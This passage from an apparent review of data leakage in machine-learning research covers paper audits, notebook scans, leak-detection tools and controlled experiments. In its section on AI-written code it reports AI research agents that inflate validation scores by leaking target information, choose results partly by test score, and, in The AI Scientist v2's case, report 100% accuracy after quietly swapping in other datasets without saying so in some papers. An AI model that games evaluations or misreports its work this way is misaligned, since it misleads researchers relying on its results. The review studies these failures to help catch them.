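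Muchlinski's study is the survey's clearest case of a tool contributing to an error. `rfImpute` has no option for marking rows as test data, unlike `mice`, the R package Kapoor and Narayanan used for the correction. `rfImpute` also needs at least some values for every variable, so it would have failed on the test rows alone, although the leaky call on the combined rows ran. Muchlinski's team might still have caused the leak with `mice`, since they could have left its option unused. Changing either package would not have helped Colaresi and Mahmood or Wang once they had the imputed file, and Kaufman's team needed to know what their columns meant to avoid their error.

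Another weakness, besides leakage, was that nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One model, by Blair and Sambanis, had an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 war onsets, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Replication with and without the original code

Kapoor and Narayanan could find these errors because the original authors had shared their code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues examined how much sharing helps other teams reproduce results. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 required data or hardware that the team could not obtain. The team spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting the original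 authors.

| Materials available | Attempted | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. The standard was lenient, because one matching experiment counted as partial success. The sample is also small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if sharing code made no difference. Rerunning shared code also repeats any mistakes in it, so the 86% figure doesn't measure how many papers reached correct conclusions.

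Lack of time was the most common reason for leaving experiments unfinished, followed by missing code. The team recorded 69 problems of 20 types. The most frequent, an ambiguous description of the implementation, affected 12 papers. Problems with data were the most closely linked to failure. In five papers the named dataset did not match the version online, and four papers did not describe their data splits. None of the replications with either problem succeeded. An author who relied on a library's default split might not have realised there was a choice to describe, but the study didn't record where the splits came from.

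Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that poorly documented code hardly mattered as long as the code was available. This is less surprising than they suggest, because a replicator can usually notice a code problem, such as an unspecified seed, only if there is code to read. Replication succeeded for six of the seven papers with code, so such problems would appear mostly in successful replications even if they did some harm. To rank the problems, the team fitted a logistic regression with 20 features to the 22 papers. They kept no test data because the sample was so small, so the model's accuracy of 0.91 is no evidence that the ranking would hold for other papers.

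### A random sample of defect-prediction papers

Software defect prediction uses machine learning to identify the parts of a program most likely to contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, sampled papers from this field at random, so their rates represent a whole literature better than Kapoor and Narayanan's totals do. They searched the Scopus database for papers from 2019 to 2023 and checked the results in random order until they had about 20 relevant papers from each year. Their final sample was 101 papers from an estimated 1,585. Two reviewers read each paper, except for a training paper that the whole team read.

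They checked for nine issues and found 427 instances, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. The total mixes serious faults with minor ones, since 50 of the instances are papers behind a paywall. These issues bear more directly on the results:

- Sixty-eight papers used performance measures that the auditors consider misleading, such as accuracy on data where few components have bugs.
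- Fifty-nine reported an average score without showing how much the scores varied.
- Forty-three gave no measure that would show whether the model was better than guessing.
- Thirty-one had no clear evaluation on unseen data. In 24 of these the reviewers found no such evaluation, and in seven they could not tell.
- Eighteen of the 46 papers with significance tests ran many tests without correcting for their number.

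The number of issues per paper did not fall over the five years. Only 19 papers linked to their code.

The audit did not cover most forms of leakage. For example, oversampling before splitting the data causes overlap leakage, but the audit's nine issues don't include the order of these steps. Of the 97 papers on classification, 42 took explicit steps to deal with rare classes, often with oversampling methods such as SMOTE.

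An earlier audit by members of the same team covered 49 defect-prediction papers and found demonstrable errors in 22 of them. It used a method that checks whether the scores in a paper could all come from the same counts of right and wrong predictions. An impossible combination proves that there is an error, but the cause might be a bug, a typing mistake or a misunderstood formula. Destefanis and colleagues did not repeat this check in the new audit, so the two error rates are not comparable.

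### Audits by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents made it possible to rerun thousands of papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for coding agents, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The company organised the effort with the research site alphaXiv. According to Hugging Face, between 15 July and 2 August participants assigned papers to their agents and published logs of the attempts, which an automated judge checked.

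Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was found to be false or contested. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the reported refutations were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one case in which the organisers withdrew a claim of error because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

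A failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested several agents on papers with different materials available. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 12% of those without code. *RECLAIM* had verified that the materials for the first group were available, so many of the failures in that group probably reflect the agent's limits.

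Dong and colleagues distinguished failed runs from faulty papers more directly. At the STAI-X 2026 conference, their agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, guided by the authors' statements of what their code could reproduce. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required no action from the authors, for example because an experiment took too long to run or the data were private. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something to clarify or fix. Human reviewers approved 20 requests in total and eventually closed them all after the authors responded.

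The ICML project confirmed that padding tokens, filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had distorted one evaluation. Libraries often add padding automatically, so a user could easily overlook it, but it is unclear from Abid's account whether a default was responsible. The project's rules also let participants run a model with different software, and Hugging Face counted this as a full reproduction if they documented the change. That is sensible for testing a paper's claims, but it means that nobody varied the software systematically. The 242 papers with conflicting results would be a good place to look for the software's effects, since the logs should show which teams changed it.

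### What an audit would need to record

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that easily available tools have helped spread common pitfalls to every field that uses machine learning. Their survey can't test this because it classifies leaks without recording the software used. They also suggest that leakage is prevalent because reporting standards don't address it, which is compatible with the first explanation.

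The other surveys have the same gap. If a paper says only "logistic regression", a replicator using scikit-learn may get different coefficients because of its default penalty. In Gundersen's scheme, the omission would probably count as an ambiguous description or a missing parameter. In the defect-prediction audit, 38 of the 97 classification papers used accuracy, which scikit-learn's classifiers report when the user calls `score`. But 61 used F1, which combines precision and recall and which `score` does not return. Without knowing which papers used scikit-learn, it is impossible to tell whether the default influenced the choice of measure.

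To identify the cause of an error, an auditor would have to record the library, its version and the exact call that produced the error. The auditor would also have to compare the code with the library's documentation and with the projects it drew on, to establish whether the researcher left a default in place, typed the value or copied it from earlier code. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) comes closest to this level of detail in its audit of methods for finding unusual graphs, such as atypical molecules, in a collection. For each fault, the auditors give the code version, file and line, and they separate evidence from code, papers, project histories and data. They also caution that a fault in released code doesn't prove that the published result came from that code.

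An audit of faulty papers also needs sound papers for comparison. If 70 of 100 papers with leakage used scikit-learn, that would be evidence against the library only if a smaller share of sound papers on similar problems used it. The audit also needs the size and structure of each dataset and some measure of the authors' experience. Auditors should also rerun each faulty analysis with only the error corrected, as Kapoor and Narayanan did.

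With version numbers, the auditor could also count errors before and after a default changed, which is more informative than comparing libraries with different users. Perhaps few papers provide enough detail for this. In the defect-prediction sample, at most 19 of 101 papers had links to code that an auditor could have followed. Authors who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't.

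## Scans of public notebooks

Readers can rarely tell from a paper which function caused an error, but they can see it in the code. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that looks for leakage in notebooks and ran it on more than 100,000 of them from GitHub. A scan this large can link leaks to particular operations, such as scaling, and count how often leaks occur in code that uses a safer alternative, but it reveals less about why people wrote the code that way.

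### Finding leakage without running the code

The program uses static analysis, so it reads the code without executing it. Old notebooks often fail to run because the data or the right library versions are missing, so a large scan would hardly be possible if it had to execute them. The analysis took 3.2 seconds per notebook on average.

The program distinguishes operations on single rows, which are harmless, from operations across rows, which can leak. A mean taken over the training rows alone is fine, but the program warns if it can trace a path from test rows, through an operation across rows, into the data that trained a model. Yang and colleagues labelled functions in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas (a library for tables) by hand. A separate label marks functions that create new rows from old ones, such as the oversampling method SMOTE.

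This short program, modelled on Yang and colleagues' own example, contains three kinds of leakage.

```python
select = SelectPercentile().fit(X_0, labels)
X = select.transform(X_0)
X_train, X_test, labels_train, labels_test = train_test_split(X, labels)

lr = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, labels_train)
lr.predict(X_test)

ridge = RidgeClassifier().fit(X, labels)
ridge.predict(X_test)
```

The analysis first labels `SelectPercentile().fit` as an operation across rows, because it compares columns using all the rows. `transform` then drops columns from each row separately, so `X` has the same rows as `X_0`. The split takes `X_test` from `X`, so `X_test` is related to both `X` and `X_0`. The analysis treats `X_train` and `X_test` as unrelated, because it counts a split as sound unless an earlier step created new rows.

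Next, it pairs each model with its data. `lr` trained on `X_train` and `ridge` on `X`, and both made predictions for `X_test`. Three rules then apply:

- **Preprocessing leakage.** `select` used `X_0`, which includes the test rows, and its result flows through `X` into the training data of both models.
- **Overlap leakage.** `ridge` trained on `X`, which contains every row of `X_test`.
- **Multi-test leakage.** Two models made predictions for `X_test`, so the program reclassifies it as validation data. No test data remain.

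Replacing the first two lines with `X = X_0.fillna(0)`, which fills missing values with zero, would remove the preprocessing warning but not the other two.

The multi-test rule is the least precise. Validation and test data pass through the same functions, so the program treats any data evaluated more than once as validation data. It then warns if it finds no data left for a final test. This warning can be wrong, because the author may have kept test data elsewhere or compared two models without choosing between them. The program can also miss this kind of leakage, because a notebook keeps only the last version of a cell that someone has edited and rerun many times.

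### Leakage in almost a third of notebooks

Yang and colleagues collected 280,994 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021 and kept the 107,603 that used scikit-learn, Keras or PyTorch. They added 670 notebooks from two Kaggle competitions, one on *Titanic* survival and one on house prices. The table gives the percentage of notebooks with each warning.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
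|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, all | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| GitHub, popular (10 or more stars) | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| GitHub, tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| GitHub, course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Kaggle, most votes | 312 | 56.1 | – | – | – |
| Kaggle, most recent | 358 | 55.8 | – | – | – |

The Kaggle rows have gaps because competitors don't receive the test labels, so they can't train on them or score models with them.

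Only 65.3% of the GitHub notebooks train a model and so could have data leakage. If nearly all the warnings come from those notebooks, about 45% of the notebooks that train a model have leakage.

Scaling is one of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage, which affected 32.9% of the notebooks that scale their data and 13.4% of those that use principal component analysis, a method that condenses many columns into a few. But leaked scaling rarely changes a score much, and Yang and colleagues often saw only marginal differences when they experimented with notebooks from their collection.

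More worryingly, 8.0% of all trained models were evaluated only on data that overlapped with their training rows. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on new data.

### What precision and recall do to the estimates

To check the program, one author read 100 randomly chosen notebooks and labelled the leaks. A second author, a trained data scientist, helped resolve disagreements between those labels and the program. They changed the original label in seven notebooks, so even someone looking for leakage makes mistakes fairly often.

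The program could analyse 94 of the 100 notebooks. It reported 41 leaks, and 40 of them were real (a precision of 97.6%). The notebooks contained 59 leaks, so it found 67.8% of them (its recall). The published rates are therefore considerably too low, because the program misses many leaks and raises few false alarms. Unsupported libraries caused six of the 19 misses, and others occurred where a notebook saved a model to a file and loaded it again.

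The hand labels give a better estimate of the overall rate than the scan does. Readers found leakage in 40 of the 100 notebooks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 50%. Most of the gap between this 40% and the scan's 29.6% comes from multi-test leakage, which the readers found in 32 notebooks and the program found in 19.

The recall estimate rests on only 59 leaks, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 78%. It could also be lower than measured, because the second author looked only at disagreements and would not have seen a leak that both the first reader and the program missed. The precision of 97.6% measures agreement with Yang and colleagues' definitions, not the share of flagged notebooks that reported inflated scores.

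### Proving that a notebook has no leak

Since Yang and colleagues' program misses about a third of leaks, a notebook that passes may still have one. In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković aim to guarantee that a notebook that gets no warning has no leak.

Abstract interpretation replaces the data with a cautious summary. For each table, their analysis records the file it came from, the columns, the range of rows, and a flag for whether any operation has combined rows. Suppose a notebook loads a file of credit applications, scales two columns to run from 0 to 1, and then splits the rows. The training and test rows occupy separate ranges, but the scaling has set the flag on both, so the analysis raises an alarm. Where the summary is uncertain, the analysis errs towards raising an alarm, which makes a proof possible.

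They define training and test data as independent if changing one input row can change either of them but never both. For example, a column has the values 3, 9, 9, 9, and the first two rows are used for training. Scaling before the split gives 0, 1 for training and 1, 1 for testing. If the 3 is changed to a 9, all four scaled values become 0, so changing one row has altered both the training and test data. If each half is scaled separately, the same change alters only the training half.

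This definition is too strict if taken literally. Scikit-learn recommends fitting the scaler on the training rows and then applying it to the test rows. Changing a training row then alters the scaled values in both sets, but nobody considers that a leak, because information may flow from training data to test data but not the other way.

Urban and colleagues ran their tool on 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions. The tool raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them correct (93% precision). Those 25 came from at most 16 notebooks, or 0.8% of the total. Yang and colleagues had reported preprocessing leakage in 56% of the Kaggle notebooks they studied.

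Urban and colleagues don't compare the two figures, but their settings may explain much of the gap. The tool followed sequences of at most five cells, while the average notebook had 24, so it would miss any leak spread over more than five. The two teams also used different competitions and lists of functions. Nobody manually checked the notebooks that raised no alarms, so the tool's recall is unknown and 0.8% is a poor estimate of how common leakage is.

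The alarms are still informative, because 15 of the 25 involved overlapping rows, including a kind of error that Yang and colleagues' program assumes does not occur. In one notebook, the author took the training rows up to `split+1` and the test rows from `split`, apparently unsure whether Python includes the end of a range, so one row landed in both sets. In other notebooks, the leak depended on the order in which someone ran the cells. A line such as `X, X_test, y, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)` reuses the name `X` for the training rows. If the user skips that cell, `X` still holds the whole dataset, and the next cell trains on all of it. The tool examined orders that a user could choose, so some of these leaks may never have happened.

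The proof covers a small formal language for handling tables. The working tool supports only part of Python and doesn't handle two names for the same table, though only 0.5% of the notebooks needed that. Because of the five-cell limit, a report of no leaks doesn't yet prove that the whole notebook is free of them. The tool also doesn't check for multi-test leakage or features that contain the answer. A guarantee without those gaps would let a journal or an employer accept an analysis as free of certain leaks without reading the code.

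### Did the tools cause the leaks?

Both scans describe code after the fact, so they can only make some explanations more likely than others.

Yang and colleagues found that 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks used pipelines, the scikit-learn feature that fits preprocessing steps on the training rows only. Of those notebooks, 18.1% still had preprocessing leakage. In the ones they inspected, authors had often left part of the preprocessing outside the pipeline, and some had used the pipeline incorrectly.

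Whether pipelines seem to help depends on which notebooks their users are compared with, and the published figures don't settle which comparison is right. Pipeline users look worse when compared with the 12.3% for all notebooks, but that figure includes notebooks that train nothing. Their rate is practically the same as the rate among notebooks that train a model, which is about 19%, and better than the 32.9% among notebooks that scale their data.

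The scans don't compare people who use pipelines with people who don't when both do the same preprocessing on the same kind of data. Kaggle would be a good place to make this comparison, since thousands of people there work on identical files. The two groups would still differ, because careful programmers are probably more likely to choose pipelines.

Experience seems to reduce some leaks more than others. Preprocessing leakage falls from 13.9% in course assignments to 4.9% in popular notebooks, roughly as one would expect if ignorance were a large part of the cause. Overlap leakage falls only from 7.4% to 5.2%, and multi-test leakage from 22.0% to 15.9%. These smaller declines are more consistent with slips and habits that experience doesn't remove, as one might expect when training and test rows are stored in the same kind of array. However, GitHub stars are a crude measure of expertise,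 and popular notebooks may train fewer models.

Tutorials had about half the overall rate of leakage, and less than a third of the overall rate of preprocessing leakage, though Yang and colleagues found some whose writers knowingly tested on training data "for the sake of simplicity". Readers who copied a typical tutorial faithfully would therefore have less leakage than average. Tutorials could be the main source of leakage only if readers learned mostly from the bad ones or made mistakes when adapting the good ones.

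Incentives may explain the high rate on Kaggle. Competitors receive the test rows without labels and win by predicting those rows well. Joining the training and test files before preprocessing may improve these predictions, and competitors are not penalized if the model would do slightly worse on other data. Those who join the files may understand leakage well. Changing a library's defaults would not alter their motive, but a competition could remove the opportunity by running submitted models on rows that nobody has seen.

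Convenience would also produce this pattern, since a competitor with two files to clean can join them and write each step once. Yang and colleagues also chose these competitions because the data needs a lot of preprocessing, so the fair comparison is probably with the 32.9% for notebooks that scale data, not the 12.3% for all notebooks. The gap is still large, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to incentives.

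The strongest hint of a design problem is the distance in the code between cause and effect. On average, 293 lines separated the operation that caused the leak from the call that trained the model. For multi-test leakage, 255 lines separated two evaluations on the same data. A reader can't see the problem at the training call, because the array passed to it includes no record of earlier operations. A tool can trace those operations more easily than a person can, which is the argument for editor plug-ins such as *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025).

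The 293-line figure is less striking than it seems, because the average notebook in the collection is 410 lines long and very long notebooks can dominate an average. In more than half of the cases, the distance exceeded a fifth of the notebook's length, which is a more typical figure. There is also no baseline for correctly fitted scalers. If they are just as far from the training call, distance may explain why notebook authors overlook leaks but not why they create them.

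### Leakage in code written by AI systems

All the notebooks in Yang and colleagues' GitHub collection come from repositories created in 2021, before AI systems wrote much analysis code. Roth expects language models to repeat the leaks in the examples they learned from. There are few measurements from 2025 and 2026, and the works below don't give a general rate of leakage in AI-written analyses.

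*SemPipes* (2026), a paper on a system for building data pipelines with language models, reports that several pipelines written by AI agents combined the training and test data before scaling or filling in missing values. The paper suggests that the models learned this from Kaggle code, which would make it an inherited setting on a very large scale. Its evidence is three files from each of two systems, AIDE and CatDB, found in what it calls a superficial search. A better count was difficult because most benchmarks for such agents don't publish the code that the agents write.

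*MLE-STAR* (2025), which describes an agent that enters Kaggle competitions, gives a similar example. A language model wrote a script that combined the training and test files and replaced missing ages and spending figures with medians from all the rows. The developers added a second model to check each script for leakage and rewrite any faulty part.

They also report one competition without the checker, in which the agent's validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868 as it refined its solution, while its accuracy on the real test data fell from 0.803 to 0.734. The agent had built features from the column it was supposed to predict. An agent that keeps whatever raises the validation score will tend to keep leaks, because leaks raise it. A human under pressure to publish has the same incentive but tries fewer versions.

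The best experiments are in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. To check whether the systems used the test labels, one experiment flipped 20% or 30% of those labels at random. A model that had not used them could score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had. Each system completed 20 runs, and the experiment did not detect either one using the test labels.

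Several runs exceeded the limit, and The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of them. The researchers found that it had evaluated its models on smaller or artificial datasets instead of the one supplied. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the substitution. The trap also couldn't detect leaked scaling, because scaling uses no labels, so the systems may still have made one of the most common preprocessing mistakes in Yang and colleagues' scan.

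Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. The researchers gave each system five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

| Share of 200 choices | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
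|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation scores, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best training and validation scores, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst training and validation scores, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst training and validation scores, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore chose partly by test score, which is multi-test leakage. Unlike the notebook scans, this is direct evidence of cause, because the researchers changed only the test scores. The component that ranks the projects receives the test results. If the developers withheld them until after the choice, the leak would be impossible, however well the underlying model followed the rule.

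Asking a language model to review the code may not be a reliable safeguard, at least with the models tested by 2025. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) gave GitHub Copilot and three other code models examples of common machine-learning mistakes. The models did poorly at noticing when the same person appeared in both training and test data. DeepSeek Coder, one of the two better models at spotting a badly split time series, had a recall of only 44%. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) used 1,904 labelled pieces of code to compare several ways of teaching models to detect leakage. The best reached an F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, of 0.72 out of 1.

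All these results come from models that are now well out of date. Current models write much better code and may have learned the correct order of steps. They also write far more code, so even a low rate of leakage could produce many faulty analyses. Running Yang and colleagues' program on a large sample of recent AI-written notebooks would be an easy way to check how common leakage is now.

A language model can also attempt the same task a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which allows an experiment that is impractical with people. Researchers could randomly assign each attempt to use plain scikit-learn, scikit-learn with a reminder about pipelines, or a library that rejects leaky steps, and then count the leaks. This would measure the effect of the tool with the user and task held constant. The results might not apply to human researchers, but they would apply directly to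 code written by language models, which is a growing share of the code researchers use.

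## Controlled experiments on leakage

Running an analysis with and without a leak shows how much the leak changes the results, which counting leaks in notebooks can't do. Roth did this on 2,047 tabular datasets, and other teams have done it with brain scans, recordings from pregnant women, and vibration data from machines. Some leaks make no measurable difference, while others raise the score of a model that can barely do better than guessing to nearly perfect.

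### Adding one error at a time

Each of Roth's datasets is for a yes-or-no prediction task, and the median one has 1,901 rows and 18 columns. He scored each analysis by five-fold cross-validation, in which each model trains on four-fifths of the rows, and then repeated the analysis with one deliberate error. He measured the change in AUC, the ranking score from the civil-war studies, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

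| Error | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling columns using all rows | 0.000 |
| Principal component analysis on all rows | +0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding categories and principal component analysis, all on all rows | −0.007 |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | +0.008 |
| Copying 10% of the test rows into the training data, with models prone to memorising | +0.013 to +0.026 |
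| Replacing each category with its average label, computed on all rows | +0.021 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 |

The AUC of a random forest typically varied by about 0.003 between seeds even without leakage, so the effect of leaked scaling is too small to distinguish from zero. Even in samples of 50 rows, leaked scaling added only 0.005. Roth's abstract gives 0.005 as the limit for all preprocessing of this kind. The three-step chain exceeds that limit, but the leaky version scored slightly lower, so leakage did not inflate the score.

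He also set aside half of the datasets to check his findings from the other half. The main effects were almost the same size in both halves, so they don't depend on a few unusual datasets.

### Why picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a researcher tests ten models on 400 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 0.80. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, so most scores will fall between 0.76 and 0.84. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 0.83. If the researcher picks the model with the highest score and reports that score, the reported accuracy will on average be about 0.03 too high, even though the model is no better than the other nine.

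More generally,

expected excess ≈ c × standard error × √(1 − r)

Here c depends on the number of models, and r is the correlation between their errors. The value of c is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so the excess grows slowly as the researcher tries more. Models tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same difficult ones, which makes r positive and the excess smaller. If r is 0.75, the excess in the example halves to 0.015.

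Chance can inflate a score much less through scaling than through selection. In a dataset of 1,901 rows, including the held-out fifth typically moves a column's average by about 1% of the column's standard deviation, and nobody picks the luckiest of several outcomes. Roth describes the bias as of order p/n, where p is the number of columns and n the number of rows. This gives the rate at which the bias shrinks, not its size. With ten times as many rows, p/n falls to a tenth, but the excess from selection falls only to about a third, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

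Roth tested the effect of size by drawing smaller samples from his larger datasets.

| Rows | Scaling on all rows | Best model by test score | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.002 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

The last row comes from a smaller group of 152 datasets, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the advantage of picking the best seed almost disappears by 10,000 rows, while the advantage of picking the best model does not. This is probably because Roth compared the chosen model with one picked at random from the same pool, so the gap includes real differences in quality between models, which are not leakage.

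### How much of the 0.040 is inflation?

Roth estimates that at around 2,000 rows, about 90% of the gain from choosing by test score is luck. He assumes that different seeds produce equally good models, so the gain from picking the best of ten seeds measures only luck. One of his experiments puts that gain at +0.045, but another puts it at +0.016 for random forests and exactly zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. He doesn't explain the difference. If 0.016 is the right measure of luck, luck accounts for only 40% of the 0.040 gain from choosing by test score.

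In Roth's control with only one model to choose from, the leaky and clean procedures should agree on average, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth suggests that this is noise, but with 2,047 datasets the gap is about 25 standard errors from zero. In a separate experiment on choosing between algorithms, AUC rose by 0.013 whether the pool contained one algorithm, five or eleven, so choosing between them can't have caused the rise. The leaky and clean procedures must differ in some other way, and the estimates for selection could be wrong by one or two hundredths in either direction.

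Roth also combined four errors in one analysis: scaling, feature selection, duplicated rows and tuning on the test set. In the median dataset, the total inflation was 3% of the sum of the separate effects. Roth attributes this to a ceiling set by the largest error. That would explain why the other errors add little, but not why the total is so far below the effect of the largest one.

The ranking probably holds despite these problems. A fifth of the median dataset is 380 rows, close to the 400 in the worked example. For ten models, the formula predicts an excess of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on how correlated their errors are. This excess is still many times the effect of leaked scaling.

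### Intervals that are too narrow

Even without a leak, a score can look more certain than it is. After five-fold cross-validation, researchers often report an interval of the average score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the five scores) / √5. This would be roughly a 95% interval if there were more scores and they were independent. But they aren't independent, because any two of the five models share three-quarters of their training rows.

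Roth withheld half of each dataset, computed the interval on the other half, and checked whether it contained the AUC on the withheld rows. The interval contained that AUC only 55% of the time, with little difference between small and large datasets. Using a larger multiplier suited to five scores raised the figure to 70%. Leaving out the division by √5 raised it to 87%.

The 55% somewhat overstates the interval's error, because the AUC on the withheld half is also an estimate. If the two halves have equal and independent sampling errors, even a correct 95% interval would contain the withheld half's AUC only about 83% of the time. The usual interval is therefore still much too narrow, but the widest version may be about right.

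A library that returns the five separate scores lets the researcher choose the formula, so the usual formula is more an inherited setting than a default.

### Labels and large numbers of columns

Preprocessing on all rows, including the test rows, can inflate test scores when it uses the labels. Roth compared two ways of turning categories into numbers. Giving each category an arbitrary code changed the AUC by less than 0.001, even when the code was computed on all rows. Replacing each category with the average label of its rows raised the AUC by 0.021, because the average for a category with only a few rows leaks the labels of its test rows. Both steps look the same in code because each is a single call to `fit_transform`.

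Feature selection also uses labels, but Roth found that doing it before the split added only 0.001 in 72 ordinary datasets. For the coin-flip program, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.76 where 0.5 is expected. The effect is larger there because the data has 50 columns for every row, and the strongest of its 10,000 chance correlations with the labels is typically about 0.28. In pure noise with the dimensions of Roth's median dataset, the strongest would be about 0.05. Real datasets also tend to have some columns that truly predict the outcome, and a selection step will find most of those with or without the test rows.

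Roth's data supports this explanation. In 49 datasets with more than one column per ten rows, leaked feature selection added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

Brain imaging data has far more columns than that. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how strongly the activity of each pair was correlated, which gives 35,778 columns per person. They kept the most relevant 5% of columns and used them to predict age, score on a reasoning test, and attention problems. The table shows the results for one of their four datasets, with 424 to 605 young people depending on the outcome. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and actual values without a leak, and the other rows give the change from that correlation.

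| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Feature selection on all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Background variables removed using all participants | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage inflated results most where the scans had the least real predictive value. Without a leak, models could not predict attention problems from the scans, but leaked feature selection produced a correlation of 0.48, which a researcher could easily publish as a discovery. The same error made little difference for age, which was already easy to predict. Leaked feature selection had the least effect on the largest of the four datasets, with almost 8,000 children, as expected if the effect grows with the number of columns per row.

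Rosenblatt and colleagues also mention a 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, which had been cited 254 times. When other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection, the model had no predictive power. The paper has since been retracted.

Leakage can also lower the score. Removing the influence of background variables using data from all participants together made predictions look worse, so a researcher who investigates only suspiciously good results would miss this leak. The effects of leakage also varied more in small samples. With 100 participants from the largest dataset, having relatives on both sides of the split changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 participants, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

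*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing without labels can bias cross-validation substantially, in either direction. For example, bias can come from keeping only the 1,000 columns that vary most before starting cross-validation, a step that leading statisticians had considered harmless. The size of the bias depends on the data, the transformation, the model and the number of rows. Roth's average of zero is therefore reassuring about typical tables but can't rule out a large error in a particular analysis.

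### Copied rows and oversampling

The harm from duplicate rows depends on how well the model can memorise them. Roth copied test rows into the training data and compared six types of model. AUC rose least for naive Bayes and logistic regression, which summarise the data in a few numbers, and most for decision trees without a depth limit, which can give every training row its own branch. When he copied 30% of the rows, AUC rose 0.064 more for decision trees than for logistic regression.

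XGBoost, which combines many trees, came in the lower half despite being a powerful method. Roth attributes this to its defaults, which limit the depth of each tree and penalise extreme predictions. A default can therefore change how much a leak inflates the score even when it plays no part in causing the leak.

The oversampling method SMOTE adds near-copies of rows instead of exact copies. It picks a row from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, then adds a new row at a random point on the line between them. If researchers apply SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, some of the new training rows are generated using test rows.

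Roth found that SMOTE and plain duplication inflated scores equally. However, his paper describes oversampling before the split in one passage and within the training rows in another, so other studies provide clearer evidence.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, generated 10,000 random points with five features and labelled a random 10% of them positive. The AUC was 0.48, as expected from guessing, when they applied SMOTE after splitting the data into training and test sets, and 0.95 when they applied it before. Balancing the classes adds about 8,000 synthetic positives to the 1,000 real ones, and SMOTE places each on a line between two neighbouring real positives. If this is done before the split, most positives in the test set are synthetic and lie on or near the same lines as those in the training set, so the model can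 score well by recognising where SMOTE placed points.

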